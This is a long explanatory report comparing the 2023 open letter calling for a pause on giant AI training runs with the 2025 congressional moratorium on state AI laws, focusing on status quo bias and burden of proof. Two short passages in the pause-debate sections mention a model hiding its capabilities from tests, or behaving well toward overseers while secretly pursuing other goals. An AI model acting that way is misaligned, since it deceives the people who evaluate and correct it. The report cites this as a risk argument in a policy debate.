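# The 2023 AI Pause Letter and the 2025 Moratorium on State AI Laws Compared

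## Two moratoria and three meanings of "status quo"

A moratorium is a halt meant to be temporary. Two have figured prominently in the American debate over how to govern artificial intelligence. The first, proposed in 2023, would have stopped AI companies from training more powerful systems. The second, proposed in 2025, would have stopped US states from enforcing their own AI laws. Neither took effect. Supporters of each said, roughly, that things should stay as they were while people learned more, and opponents said that the moratorium would change a great deal.

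The first proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, eight days earlier. The pause would have applied to training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. The size of a run is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. If the labs would not stop quickly, the letter asked governments to make them. It had 27,565 signatures by early May, but no leading lab agreed to the pause, no government imposed one, and the six months ended that September.

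In May 2025, House Republicans included the second proposal in H.R. 1, their tax and spending bill. The proposal would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. This is a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, who had suggested a "learning period", a time-limited halt on new AI rules while policymakers study the technology. Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, points out that the House version was much broader than Thierer's, which dealt mainly with rules on AI developers. The House passed the bill with the provision on 22 May, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision (Axios, 2025).

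The pause letter would have stopped the largest training runs while lawmaking sped up, with developers helping policymakers "dramatically accelerate" the building of AI governance. The state-law moratorium would have suspended state rules while AI development continued. Supporters defended both as ways to gain time, in 2023 for labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols, and in 2025 for Congress to write a national law. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* made this case for the moratorium. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, also backed it, even though he had signed his own state's AI Act. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), he wanted state laws suspended for several years to give Congress time to act.

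The symmetry is far from perfect, since the pause letter primarily asked companies to stop for six months, whereas H.R. 1 would have bound the states by law for ten years. Still, a week after the Senate vote, Parmy Olson (2025) noted the resemblance in a Bloomberg column, *Europe’s AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop*. She observed that the "pause" had passed from people who wanted to restrain AI to people who wanted to restrain its regulators. Executives of 46 large companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had just asked the European Union to delay its AI Act, as The Sun reported, and Olson called this a blunt suggestion, like the one from 2023. The European request achieved more than either American campaign. A regulation that took effect in July 2026 delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook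 Washington is arguing about*.

Both American ideas have also come back. Within five months of the Senate vote, Republican lawmakers were circulating new language against state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the House produced a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the leading AI lab Anthropic, said the AI industry must slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

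The names of the proposals are disputed. Axios (2025) reported in June that, while the 2025 provision was before the Senate, its drafters had changed "moratorium" in the text to "temporary pause". Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee called it the moratorium "now rebranded", and opponents generally preferred "ban". The Axios story on the final vote uses "ban", "moratorium" and "pause" for the same provision within a few sentences. "Pause" sounds harmless and "ban" sounds permanent, so either word favors one side. This report uses "moratorium" as the general term for both proposals because it implies that the halt was meant to end, but not that it would have. "The pause letter" and "the pause" refer to the 2023 proposal, following the letter's own wording.

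### Why both sides want to own the status quo

The side that bears the burden of proof loses if it fails to make its case. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears it, so the defendant goes free if the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, however suspicious the jury remains. In policy debates, where no judge assigns the burden, it falls by custom on whoever wants a change. A campaigner who can present a proposal as preserving the status quo therefore shifts the burden to the other side.

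The burden of proof matters a lot for AI because so much of the evidence either side would need does not exist yet. The pause letter asked for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That standard protects the accused in court, but here it works against the developer, who has to establish that a system is safe and loses if nobody can tell. Supporters of the state-law moratorium put the burden on the states. Lichfield quotes Kevin Frazier, writing in the magazine *Reason*, and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, who both argued that existing law already deals with many harms from AI. On that view, a state should find a gap in existing law before passing a new AI law. Lichfield himself says "it's impossible to say" whether existing law will cover every case. If he is right, the burden of proof decides the outcome, because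 states will often be unable to show a gap in advance and the industry will be unable to show that there will be none.

Another reason to want the label is status quo bias, the tendency to stick with an existing arrangement more often than one would choose it if it weren't marked as existing. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) named the bias and reported the first experiments on it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, who each saw only one version of any question. In one question, students had to choose among four ways to divide a national highway-safety commission's budget between safer cars and safer roads. The neutral version listed the four splits. In the other versions, one split was the commission's current budget, and students could keep it or shift money to reach one of the other three.

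Students were asked to split a budget between cars and roads, and the money would have bought the same things in every version of the question. With neutral wording, 5 of 28 (18%) chose to give 70% to cars and 30% to roads. When that split was the current budget, 25 of 48 (52%) chose it. When a different split was current, 13 of 80 (16%) did.

That is the most dramatic of the four splits. Support for an even division rose only from 21% with neutral wording to 32% when it was the current budget. Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a line to the combined answers from six of their questions, which is a better guide to the usual size of the effect. If a share *N* of people choose an option under neutral wording, about 0.17 + 0.83*N* choose it when it is the status quo, and about 0.83*N* when something else is. Two options that would otherwise split people evenly would therefore get roughly 59% and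 41%. They used an election as a metaphor, in which an incumbent whom only 39% of voters would pick on neutral terms could still win narrowly.

These were small groups of unpaid students making imaginary choices, but the result has mostly held up. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, a preregistered study, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with two online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. They found the bias in three of the four, most strongly in the highway budget, and little sign of it when people chose the color of a car. They suggest that this is because changing a color costs nothing and has a predictable result, whereas people may read hidden costs and uncertain outcomes into the other decisions. If so, labeling an option the status quo seems likely to affect decisions about AI policy, where the costs and outcomes of a change are very uncertain. This is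 an extrapolation, since nobody in these studies was choosing an AI policy.

It can also be sensible to prefer an existing arrangement that has worked for years, since change is disruptive and the arrangement has at least been shown to work. In both disputes, however, the existing arrangement had little track record. GPT-4 had been public for about a week when the institute proposed it as the ceiling. Many of the state AI laws at issue in 2025 were a year or two old, and some had not yet come into force.

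The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the reversal test to check for the bias. The test is to see whether someone who objects to a change in one direction would welcome a change in the other. Applying it requires knowing the starting point. The highway students knew it because the question included the current budget. In the two AI disputes, each side could truthfully name a different starting point.

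### Level, trend and authority

"Status quo" can mean at least three things. The participants did not sort them out, and the distinction is this reference's own:

- *Status quo as level*: AI systems, or laws, stay as they stand on a given date.
- *Status quo as trend*: AI development, or lawmaking, continues as it has been going.
- *Status quo as authority*: the people now entitled to decide stay entitled to decide.

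For a car moving at sixty miles an hour, the level is its position on the road, the trend is its speed, and the authority belongs to the driver. Braking is a sharp change in the trend, but it is also the only way to keep the car near its current position.

If the status quo in March 2023 was a level of AI capability, the pause would have preserved it, because GPT-4 would have stayed the upper limit for six months while researchers worked on making existing systems safer and more accurate. But labs had been training successively larger models, so the pause would have broken the status quo if it was a trend. The letter's main complaint was about this "race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models". The institute and its critics agreed on these facts but disagreed about whether the baseline was the race or the current models.

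If "status quo" refers to who has authority over AI training, the letter's first request, a voluntary pause, would have preserved it, because AI companies in 2023 already decided for themselves what to train. The fallback, a moratorium by government order, would have changed the status quo by taking that decision away from them. The institute openly disliked the existing arrangement, writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

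The status quo is harder to define for state AI law in May 2025, starting with the level of regulation. Freezing the law as it stood would have meant keeping existing state AI laws and blocking new ones, which is close to the federal pause on "new or pending" laws that the American Innovators Network described. But *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) notes that the House provision covered current as well as future state rules. Lichfield thought it would rule out nearly all state laws on how people use AI, such as an Illinois law against hiring tools that infer an applicant's race from a zip code. The moratorium would therefore have lowered the level of regulation where laws were already in force. Colorado's AI Act had passed but not yet taken effect, so whether the moratorium would have lowered the level there depends on whether one counts duties in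 effect or laws enacted. A company in Denver would have kept the same duties it had in May 2025, while a law the state had passed would have become unenforceable.

AI lawmaking was increasing. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, Thierer wrote that over 1,000 AI-related measures were pending in the United States. He wanted a moratorium because he expected this trend to leave companies that operate nationwide with a patchwork of differing state rules to follow all at once. Critics writing for Tech Policy Press saw the same activity as states supplying safeguards that Congress had failed to pass. Either way, a ten-year halt on enforcement would have been an abrupt break with what legislatures were doing.

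The 2025 moratorium would also have changed who had authority over AI. In May 2025, states could regulate AI wherever Congress had not overridden them, and they would have lost most of that freedom for ten years. Opponents relied heavily on this point. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* invokes the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. A supporter could reply that Congress has long been entitled to preempt state law on interstate commerce, so it would only be using authority it already had. That reply has some force as constitutional law, but a state attorney general might still have been left with a statute she could not enforce.

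On most of these counts the state-law moratorium looks like a departure, so it is puzzling that anyone could sincerely defend it as keeping things as they were. It is much less puzzling if its supporters were thinking instead of the trend in AI development, which had gone on for years with few rules written specifically for it. The moratorium would have let that development continue, while the pause the letter called for would have interrupted it.

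## Why supporters saw the 2023 pause as holding still

Supporters of the pause thought that AI development had already gone off course by March 2023 and that stopping would help correct it. The Future of Life Institute began its letter with the Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 guidelines that call on people to plan for advanced AI as carefully as its importance requires. According to Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, over 5,000 scientists had signed the principles, and many of them now worked at the largest labs. Yet the institute wrote that in "recent months" labs had become "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control.

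The words "recent months" matter because, if the race was only a few months old, careful planning was the older arrangement and the race departed from it. On this reading, the institute was relying on status quo as trend, using the trend from before the race began. A WIRED article, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, gives this some support. Google had built powerful language models but held them back over ethical concerns, until excitement about OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, appeared to push it into rushing out a rival called Bard. OpenAI followed ChatGPT with GPT-4 less than four months later.

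These facts concern product releases, but the institute asked labs to stop training. Labs had been training larger models for years. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and the far larger GPT-3 in June 2020. The recent history therefore supports a halt on releases better than one on training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter, ended up close to this view. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he said that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted a moratorium on deployment until developers had good safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to release. He worried most about companies giving new systems to 100 million people without any outside review.

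The institute next said that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident" that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger grounds for confidence when a system could do more. Here the status quo means the current level of AI capability. Existing systems may stay, but a more powerful one has to wait until somebody makes the case for it. Peter Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, signed for a modest version of this reason. He told WIRED that he was not personally concerned about existential dangers, but that people had barely had time to explore ChatGPT before the upgrade to GPT-4. He wanted some experience of how people use and misuse such systems "before racing to build the next one".

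The institute quoted OpenAI to show that the condition was reasonable. The company had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now." The quotation was a shrewd choice because it makes the pause look like OpenAI's own plan brought forward, although OpenAI had agreed only that such a point might come. It also leaves authority with the labs.

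The pause was to include "all key actors" and be "public and verifiable". Both WIRED and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the institute did not explain how anyone would verify it. This omission matters because outsiders can't check that a lab has stopped unless they know who has large amounts of computing power and what they are doing with it. The letter does propose a system for tracking this, but policymakers and developers were to build it during the pause. If labs had started the pause on trust, its first months would have been public but not verifiable.

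The Future of Life Institute did not hide that its fallback, a government moratorium, would take authority away from the labs. In the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that leaders needed the technical and legal means to halt dangerous development, and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now." The institute was willing to add new controls over AI development and let someone other than the labs use them.

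Lawmaking was supposed to speed up during the pause. The Future of Life Institute wanted new regulators for AI, watermarks to distinguish real content from synthetic, a system of auditing and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. It also wanted institutions that could cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy. If the status quo is the trend in lawmaking, these proposals would not have held it still. The institute's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, gave a partial answer to this in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He said that technology was moving much faster than policymaking and that the pause was meant to let policymaking catch up. He wanted to stop the gap between them from growing.

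### What the pause would have left alone

The Future of Life Institute described the pause as "merely a stepping back" from the race, not a pause on AI development in general. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter, gave more detail. Companies could keep selling the systems already on the market, people could keep using them, and most research could continue. The pause applied only to training models larger than GPT-4, which the institute said only "a very small pool of actors" could do. When Senator Josh Hawley described the letter at the May hearing as a call to stop any further AI development, Marcus corrected him, saying that it covered systems like GPT-5 and was supportive or neutral about all other research.

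A teacher who used ChatGPT to write quizzes would have noticed no difference on the first day of the pause. The product might even have improved, since the institute wanted labs to make existing systems more accurate and reliable. The letter ends by promising a long "AI summer" in which people "reap the rewards" of what labs had already built. The phrase plays on "AI winter", the field's name for a period when funding and interest collapse. It is the letter's plainest appeal to the status quo as a level. Readers were meant to picture keeping everything they had, while the pause withheld only systems that did not yet exist.

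The institute even thought that the labs would like a pause. Its FAQ suggests that they kept training larger models partly because they felt competitive pressure. A lab that stopped alone would fall behind, but none would lose ground to the others if they all stopped at once, so the pause had to include all the key actors. There is also less reason to protect this trend as the status quo if most of the participants would rather slow it down. However, the institute offered little evidence that the labs felt this way beyond its own belief and their public statements about risk.

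The pause could not work unless someone defined "more powerful than GPT-4," which the letter does not do. The FAQ proposes using compute, the total amount of calculation in a training run, as a stand-in for power. Governments or labs would set a threshold, and nobody could start a run that needed more compute. Compute is useful here because a lab can estimate it before training a model but can test the model's abilities only afterward. The institute offered the threshold only as an example and gave no number. Setting it at GPT-4's level would have been awkward because OpenAI had published few details about how it made GPT-4.

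A fixed compute threshold also doesn't hold capability still, because better algorithms get more from the same compute. Suppose the limit is the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, and researchers then find a method that gets the same results with half as much. A lab could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed twice GPT-4's compute under the old method. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar point at the Senate hearing. He called compute the easiest place to draw a line for licensing AI systems, but said the line would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents.

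A month earlier Altman had gone further, telling an audience at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways", as AIwire (2023) reported. To the extent that he was right, a limit on compute would have allowed a good deal of progress. Tegmark still thought computing power was a great place to start. Few companies make the specialized chips, and data centers use so much power that, he told Albergotti, "You can detect it from space." But he did not find it reassuring that models were getting smaller and more efficient, and compared this to learning how to fit a nuclear weapon into a suitcase. A fixed compute threshold would probably have kept AI near its 2023 level for six months, but it would not have done so for several years.

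### Making developers show safety first

The letter sets a minimum length for the pause but no clear test for ending it. The six months could have passed without anyone showing that the systems were safe. The standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt is also less settled than it sounds. In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute claims "ample legal precedent" for it and cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That is a much weaker standard, because a regulator could find a risk reasonable and still have plenty of doubt that the system was safe.

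Many people who wanted a pause thought a simple six-month pause was too weak. Later in 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Many participants had signed the letter, but the organizers couldn't find one who would argue for its proposal, according to *Pause For Thought*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Some participants wanted the pause to end after a particular event instead of on a set date. David Manheim's version would last until governments had set up an agency, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration, to examine the most advanced models for signs of danger. The agency would fast-track small systems and trivial new uses of existing ones.

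Holly Elmore, an activist who was leading protests at Meta's San Francisco office, wanted an indefinite global moratorium on the most advanced models, lasting until it was safe to continue. She thought companies should have to prove that advanced AI was safe, whereas the public currently had to prove that it was dangerous. Elmore used "status quo" to mean the existing course of AI development, not a pause. She hoped that campaigning for a pause would shift people's baseline to a world without artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task), so that they would feel less as though they were giving something up. She was proposing to change the baseline deliberately, much as Samuelson and Zeckhauser did when they told some students which highway budget was the current one.

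*Shifting the burden of proof* gives the fullest argument for requiring developers to show that their models are safe before releasing them. The essay is about evaluations, the tests that specialists run to find out whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a team tests a new model for three months and finds nothing alarming. If the burden of proof is on the team, the company may release the model, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. If the burden is on the company, the same result isn't enough, and the model stays unreleased until the company produces positive evidence that it is safe.

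The essay puts the burden on developers mainly because the stakes are lopsided. A company that wrongly releases a dangerous system could permanently destroy or disempower humanity, while a regulator that wrongly holds back a safe one would delay its benefits by a few years or decades. Tests may also miss dangers, particularly if a model has learned to hide what it can do, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. The developer is also best placed to find out whether a system is safe, since it usually has more money, more expertise and better access to the model than any outside auditor. Drug regulation already works similarly. A pharmaceutical company must do extensive research and report the risks before the FDA decides whether to let it sell a new drug.

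Tegmark also wanted "an FDA for AI", but Albergotti pointed out that a drug has already been made by the time it can be tested. The FDA decides what companies may sell, while the pause was about what labs may create. Tegmark replied that governments also restrict research on dangerous viruses, long before there is any product. Such rules can therefore exist, but it is harder to say how a lab could show that a model is safe before training it. *Shifting the burden of proof* avoids this question by dealing only with existing models. Even for those, it concedes in a footnote that nobody has concrete answers about what evidence would be enough. One suggestion is that researchers should fully or almost fully understand how a model makes decisions, which they could not do in 2023.

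A rule that developers must prove safety is a ban of unknown length if no developer can meet the standard. Opponents of a pause objected to this, while the essay accepts it and recommends erring on the side of caution. The disagreement is largely about how bad the worst outcome could be. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may accept many years of delay, while someone who expects little worse than extra spam from advanced AI has no reason to. The argument from lopsided stakes is stronger than the letter's picture of a long summer because it doesn't depend on what the status quo is, and would justify a halt even if the halt were a drastic change.

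### What happened to the letter

Signatures came in quickly, but the reported counts are hard to reconcile. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March 2023. Two days later, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the number at more than 1,800. Akhil claimed over 30,000 in a newsletter the same day, which is more than the 27,565 the institute counted in early May. The most likely explanation is that Akhil's figure included names that nobody had checked.

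According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, the early signatories included people impersonating Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute removed the false names and displayed new ones only after verifying them. It explained in its FAQ that someone had shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and that people had added some names maliciously. By then the prominent signatures were real, but not all of those signatories agreed with the letter. Institute staff had written the text after consulting experts including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories saw it only when they were asked to sign. Emad Mostaque, head of the AI company Stability AI, signed and then tweeted that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea.

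No coordinated pause followed. "Nobody's pausing," Senator Cory Booker said at the May hearing, and Marcus agreed that a pause wasn't realistic. Marcus said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were. Tegmark told Albergotti in September that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. By that measure, he considered the letter an overwhelming success. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) likewise concluded that the organizers had lost the battle over the pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. By then, Aguirre was putting his hopes in a summit the British government would hold in November.

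Even if the labs had agreed to a pause, it might not have stopped anything. An early draft of the letter, quoted by WIRED, called on labs to stop training "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". OpenAI told WIRED that it was not training GPT-5, and the final version omits the phrase. Altman repeated the denial at MIT in April, saying "We are not and won't for some time" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). In the Senate on 16 May, he said that OpenAI had no plans to train it in the next six months. (Tech Policy Press prints this sentence under Hawley's name, but *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI* attributes it to Altman, and it makes sense only coming from him.) On 13 November he confirmed that the company was working on GPT-5. This is consistent with his earlier statements, because work on a model can begin well before the main training run.

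A six-month pause starting on the date of the letter would have ended on 22 September. If Altman's statements were true, OpenAI was not going to train GPT-5 in that time, so the pause would have changed little for the company. Six-month gaps between major training runs were already normal for OpenAI. *Pause For Thought* reports that most people in the later debate expected AI companies generally to have similar gaps, because the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big run. The evidence is far from complete, because Altman was speaking only about GPT-5 and outsiders could not check what else OpenAI was training. Google was also developing a new model called Gemini, as The Decoder (2023) noted in June, and a pause might have delayed it if its training run was large enough to be covered.

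OpenAI could have accepted a six-month pause without changing its plans, but six months was too short for the governance work supporters wanted done. The institute had asked for "at least" six months and admitted in its FAQ that this work would "undoubtedly take longer". If labs had waited until it was finished, the pause would probably have applied to GPT-5 as well.

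## Why opponents saw the pause as the departure

Opponents of the pause mostly started from how governments usually treat new technology, which is to let people build it. Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of AI models at the research group EleutherAI, relied on this openly in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), her essay for the online debate that West hosted. Governments don't pause most new technologies, she wrote, so "the burden of proof is on those who advocate for such a moratorium". She thought people should support one only if the benefits clearly and significantly outweighed the costs. Set out in steps, her argument runs roughly like this:

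1. Governments do not enforce pauses on most new technologies.
2. A moratorium would therefore treat AI differently from most new technologies.
3. Anyone who wants to treat one technology differently has to make the case for it.
4. So supporters of a moratorium bear the burden of proof, and they meet it only if the benefits clearly and significantly outweigh the costs.

Belrose stated only the first step and the conclusion of her argument. She treats the status quo as a trend in which companies keep developing AI, as they have kept developing most other things. On that view, a model twice as powerful as GPT-4 would continue the trend, while a halt would depart from it.

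Holly Elmore replied that Belrose "could have stopped here", because this was where they really disagreed. Another commenter showed that the burden of proof depends on the comparison. People don't usually bring more intelligent life forms to live with them, which would put the burden on AI developers, but they also don't usually pause the writing of new computer programs, which would put it back on Elmore. Both observations are true, as is Belrose's first step, but that step settles little until someone shows that AI resembles most new technologies in the ways that matter, and much of the debate was about whether it does.

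### Does a change need an especially strong case?

One reader enjoyed Belrose's essay but called its opening "an invalid deduction", arguing that people should support a pause whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected downsides, even slightly. ("Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives counts as 100 lives.) On this view, neither action nor inaction is favored by default, and the rarity of pauses proves little, because governments may have wrongly failed to pause some technologies, and few others may have been dangerous enough to make a pause worth considering.

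Another commenter defended the extra hurdle with a thought experiment in which a national leader is deciding whether to censor a professor whose views have no merit. An adviser calculates that censorship would do slightly more good than harm, even after counting side effects such as scaring other professors into silence. The commenter argued that the leader should probably still refuse, because such calculations often go wrong and the general rule against censorship is a safer guide. The commenter wanted a similar rule against banning technologies based on abstract arguments, and asked whether anyone would have paused bicycles until they were proven safe.

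The first reader answered with the example of a hunter whose gun seems 51% likely to shoot him in the face and 49% likely to hit the tiger he needs to eat. The hunter should put the gun down, even if he can't say exactly what is wrong with it. The reader argued that if people tend to underestimate the costs of a pause, they should correct the estimate rather than set a higher bar for pausing.

This seems the better answer. Suppose someone puts the benefits of a pause at 10 and the downsides at 8. If such estimates usually miss half the downsides, the true figure is closer to 16, and the pause is a bad idea. If the 8 already includes that correction, the pause is worthwhile, and requiring further justification would count the missed downsides twice.

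Belrose's premise could still work as a rule of thumb if heavy-handed intervention had a record of doing more harm than its supporters expected, and Adam Thierer thought it did. His *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) cited the claim that regulation had "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation, meaning it had kept engineers from improving their designs by trial and error. In R Street's *Weekend Interview*, he called nuclear power "the ultimate example" of a technology regulated out of existence as a precaution.

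*Pause For Thought*, by Scott Alexander, makes a similar argument. It says that after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created in 1975, the United States built no nuclear plants until 2023 and had no major nuclear accident. This oversimplifies the history, since many reactors already under way opened after 1975, and one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. But Alexander's broader point is plausible. Regulators usually do prevent bad things, but they also prevent a lot of good things.

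This record supports some suspicion of new restrictions, but it is weaker evidence against the pause letter. The cases involve decades of regulation rather than a six-month halt, and they come from industries whose worst accidents humanity could survive. Belrose's hurdle is reasonable if AI is like those industries, but a history of overcautious regulation of power stations is much less relevant if AI could destroy humanity.

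In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) also addressed the burden of proof, writing that his preferred policy treats new AI as "innocent until proven guilty", while precaution treats it as guilty until proven innocent, a standard that people generally reject as unfair to individuals. The pause letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt also comes from criminal trials. Courts protect the accused partly because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. The comparison helps Thierer only if wrongly blocking an AI system is likewise worse than wrongly allowing it, which *Shifting the burden of proof* denies.

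### Would a pause make AI less safe?

Belrose thought a pause would increase the chance of catastrophe, so her case did not rest on the burden of proof. One reason was that a pause would damage research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Researchers make progress by trying an idea on a model, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. During a pause they could do this only with models no more powerful than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could "already align pretty well". She treated jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into breaking its rules, as a separate problem, since even the best people can be manipulated. She feared a return to something like the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no broadly capable model to study and, in her view, produced theories that were often misleading.

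Belrose was also optimistic about the methods developers already had. Parents can't read or rewrite a child's brain, yet most children grow up to share the values of their culture. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI model, and training adjusts those numbers toward whatever earns good feedback. A secret plan to kill people wouldn't help a model earn good feedback, so Belrose expected training to remove it.

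Several commenters thought she was confusing access with understanding. The numbers in a model come without labels, and researchers needed weeks or months to work out what tiny parts of older models did. According to *Pause For Thought*, Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes suggested that a model trained to behave well might be nice to people who have power over it while secretly having different goals. If so, its good behavior in training would be weak evidence of how it would act once nobody could correct it.

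Commenters also doubted that researchers would run out of work. One guessed that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of PhD theses. Another pointed out that a pause would also stop capabilities from advancing, so alignment research could slow down without falling further behind, and governments would gain time to write rules. Belrose conceded that researchers would not return to pure theory, but still expected the quality of their work to drop considerably. Her critics are more convincing about a six-month pause, because GPT-4 was new and researchers had barely started studying it. Belrose's point would be much stronger against a ten-year pause.

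The length of a pause matters even more for Belrose's next objection, the "hardware overhang". Chips would keep improving during a pause, but labs couldn't use them for larger training runs until it ended. Labs could then use all of that improvement at once, and AI would advance in a sudden jump instead of small steps. Belrose thought small steps were far safer, because developers can find the faults in one model before they build the next, and can use well-tested models to help align new ones.

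Belrose noted that from 2006 to 2021 the performance of graphics chips, which labs use to train AI, doubled every 2.5 years for a given price. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, but only about 15% in six months (2<sup>0.2</sup> ≈ 1.15). Labs could have made the jump bigger by stockpiling chips, but better hardware alone would have created very little overhang during the pause the institute requested.

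A ten-year pause is a more serious matter, though Belrose's essay partly addresses that too. She argued that AI is unlikely to leap ahead by default, because extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns. If that is right, 16 times as much computing power would also produce a smaller leap than one might expect.

Some pause supporters proposed ways to avoid the overhang. One commenter wanted the pause to last until the world agreed on a solution to alignment, when a sudden jump would be less dangerous. This works only if governments can maintain the pause until then. Another commenter suggested capping training runs at about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly five times the commenter's estimate for GPT-4, and doubling the cap every year. On Belrose's figures, chips improve by about 32% a year for a given price, so the cap would rise faster than chips improved and cheaper hardware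 would not pile up unused. This would limit how fast training runs grow while avoiding much of the overhang problem. Belrose doubted that governments would manage anything so careful. She expected the end of a pause to be rushed or haphazard, with the decision becoming a political fight that had little to do with safety.

### Who would enforce it?

Belrose thought that a pause would probably not cover the whole world, and that it would be dangerous if it did. If only some countries joined, the researchers who cared least about safety would work for labs elsewhere, illegal labs would rent computing power abroad, and governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead. Belrose feared that making every country comply would take a global government, which might become a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, added that a pause might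 never end.

In the comments, Belrose estimated a roughly 30–40% chance of tyranny if a global pause worked, and a 1–2% chance of existential catastrophe from failing to align AI. By her estimates, a successful pause would be far more dangerous than the misalignment it was meant to prevent.

But she also thought success very unlikely, which lowers the risk of campaigning for a pause. If campaigners have a 5% chance of getting a global pause that works, the added risk of tyranny is just under 2% (0.05 × 0.35), about the same as her estimate of the risk from AI itself. Someone who starts with a higher estimate of the risk from AI will reach a different answer. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties normally fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work. The gap between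 2% and 20% fits David Manheim's impression after the debate that the participants disagreed mainly about predictions, and much less about values.

Manheim also thought Belrose was too pessimistic about treaties. According to *Pause For Thought*, he argued that most do some good even when they fall short, and that none has led to global tyranny. He cited limits on nuclear weapons and the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, replied that many countries had built nuclear weapons anyway. Manheim later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued, though not close to impossible. The other precedents are only loosely similar to an AI moratorium. Industry could replace CFCs with a more expensive alternative, but a government that gave up advanced AI might expect any country that cheated to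 gain a large military advantage.

### Thierer and competition with China

Thierer, whose learning period later inspired the state-law moratorium, considered a pause futile because, as he argued in his June 2023 study, many countries would never stop developing AI while their adversaries carried on. He noted that US agencies had allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in the 2022 fiscal year, 209% more than in 2018. In the same month as the pause letter, the British government published an AI plan that included £900 million for computing facilities. These figures support his view that a pause would have gone against a trend driven by governments as well as companies.

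He also objected to the surveillance that a worldwide ban might require. To block only the dangerous kinds of AI, officials would have to watch everything scientists worked on, which might frighten them away from useful research. This is a good objection to the most sweeping proposals, but it hardly applies to a short pause on the largest training runs, which only a handful of companies could carry out.

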